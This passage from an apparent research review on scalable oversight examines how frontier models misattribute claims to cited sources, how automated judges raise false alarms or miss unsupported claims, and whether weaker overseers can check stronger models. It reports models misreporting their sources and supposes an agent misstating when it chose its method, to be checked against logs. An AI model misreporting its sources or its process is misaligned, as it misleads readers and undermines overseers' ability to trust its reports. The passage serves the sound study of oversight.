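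*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower figures. In reports by 11 frontier models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to relevant pages, but a judge found the facts supported in only 39% to 77% of cases. Newer models didn't always do better. Scores fell from 77% to 54% between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and from 59% to 48% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but rose from 52% to 59% between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6.

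Models also scored lower when they searched more. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's score fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%. Onweller and colleagues conclude that too much information makes models misreport their sources. The scoring method may also have contributed, because the judge compared each sentence with each of its citations separately, so a sentence that correctly combined two pages could fail against both. If longer searches led to more such sentences, false alarms would account for part of the fall. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's verdicts to calibrate it, but they don't report how often it was wrong.

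### The cost of false alarms, and of avoiding them

False alarms use up the human attention that scalable oversight is supposed to save. Huang and colleagues spent over 400 hours labeling and auditing 944 claims, or roughly 25 minutes per claim. Leaving out errors they had planted, they found that 27% of claims were unsupported. At that share, a report with 300 claims would have 81 unsupported ones. At the rates in the table, DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 would raise 18 false alarms on this report, and VeriScore would raise 138. At 25 minutes each, reviewers would spend 7.5 hours on DeepFact-Eval's false alarms and 57.5 hours on VeriScore's. Despite raising more false alarms, VeriScore would miss about 19 of the unsupported claims, compared with about 16 for DeepFact-Eval.

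False alarms also penalize valid synthesis, one of the main reasons to use a capable model. The citation check in *CompareDR* (2026) allows several pieces of evidence to support a claim together, but the judge is not allowed to infer missing premises. This rule protects readers from unsupported leaps, though it could also lead a judge to reject a correct conclusion because the report left out a step that any specialist would know.

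A judge's wrong complaints can do further damage when a policy revises its work in response. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers using feedback from a judge that couldn't see the instructions. The share of instructions that the answers met fell from 84% to 70%. Asking the model to revise without any feedback raised the share to 87%. This judge lacked information, but a judge that mistook rewording for error could also lead a policy to change correct text.

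A looser cut-off reduces these problems but lets through more real errors, as the earlier calculation for BERT on reworded claims showed. GPT-Researcher was lenient on research reports, wrongly rejecting only 1% of supported claims but accepting 78% of unsupported ones. Accepting unsupported claims may be the worse failure for an overseer of a highly capable policy, because people are less likely to catch the remaining errors themselves.

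### Can overseers keep up?

The best reason to doubt this argument is that overseers improve too. Replacing Qwen3-32B with GPT-5 in DeepFact-Eval was alone enough to raise its accuracy from 72.5% to 87.2%. Recent judges also seem to handle rewording better than older metrics, as in Demir and Canbaz's legal test.

People can judge claims more accurately with help from better models. Specialists working alone correctly judged only 60.8% of the known-answer claims that Huang and colleagues had hidden among the others. After three rounds of auditing the verdicts and evidence of increasingly strong checkers, they reached 90.9%. In one round, they corrected 80% of their errors where the checker had been right. When both had been wrong, they never found the right answer. Help from a checker may therefore do little about errors that people and the checker both miss.

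The success of FaithLens, a small checker from Si and colleagues, suggests that an overseer may not need to be as capable as the model it oversees. Access to the source can matter more than capability. In Kumar and colleagues' tests on annotated answers, the most capable judge had an F1 score of 0.217 without the source, while a mid-tier judge with the source scored 0.336.

Checking can also be easier than solving. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems, step by step. Each model consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had solved correctly. Accepting every step would have made the two shares equal, so the models must have rejected more wrong steps than right ones. Zhou and colleagues' results are less encouraging. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65% even as the checkers became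 more capable.

Results from summarization may not apply to code and mathematics, where an overseer can often run a check instead of reading an argument. A test suite executes a program, and a proof checker follows formal rules, so rewording doesn't affect either result. Someone still has to make sure that the tests cover what the user wanted and that the formal statement means the same as the original problem.

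Agents' work falls between these cases. An overseer can rerun an experiment to confirm a reported number if the agent saved the code and data. But if the agent says that it chose its method before seeing the results, the overseer has to compare that statement with the log, because rerunning the experiment won't show when the agent chose it.
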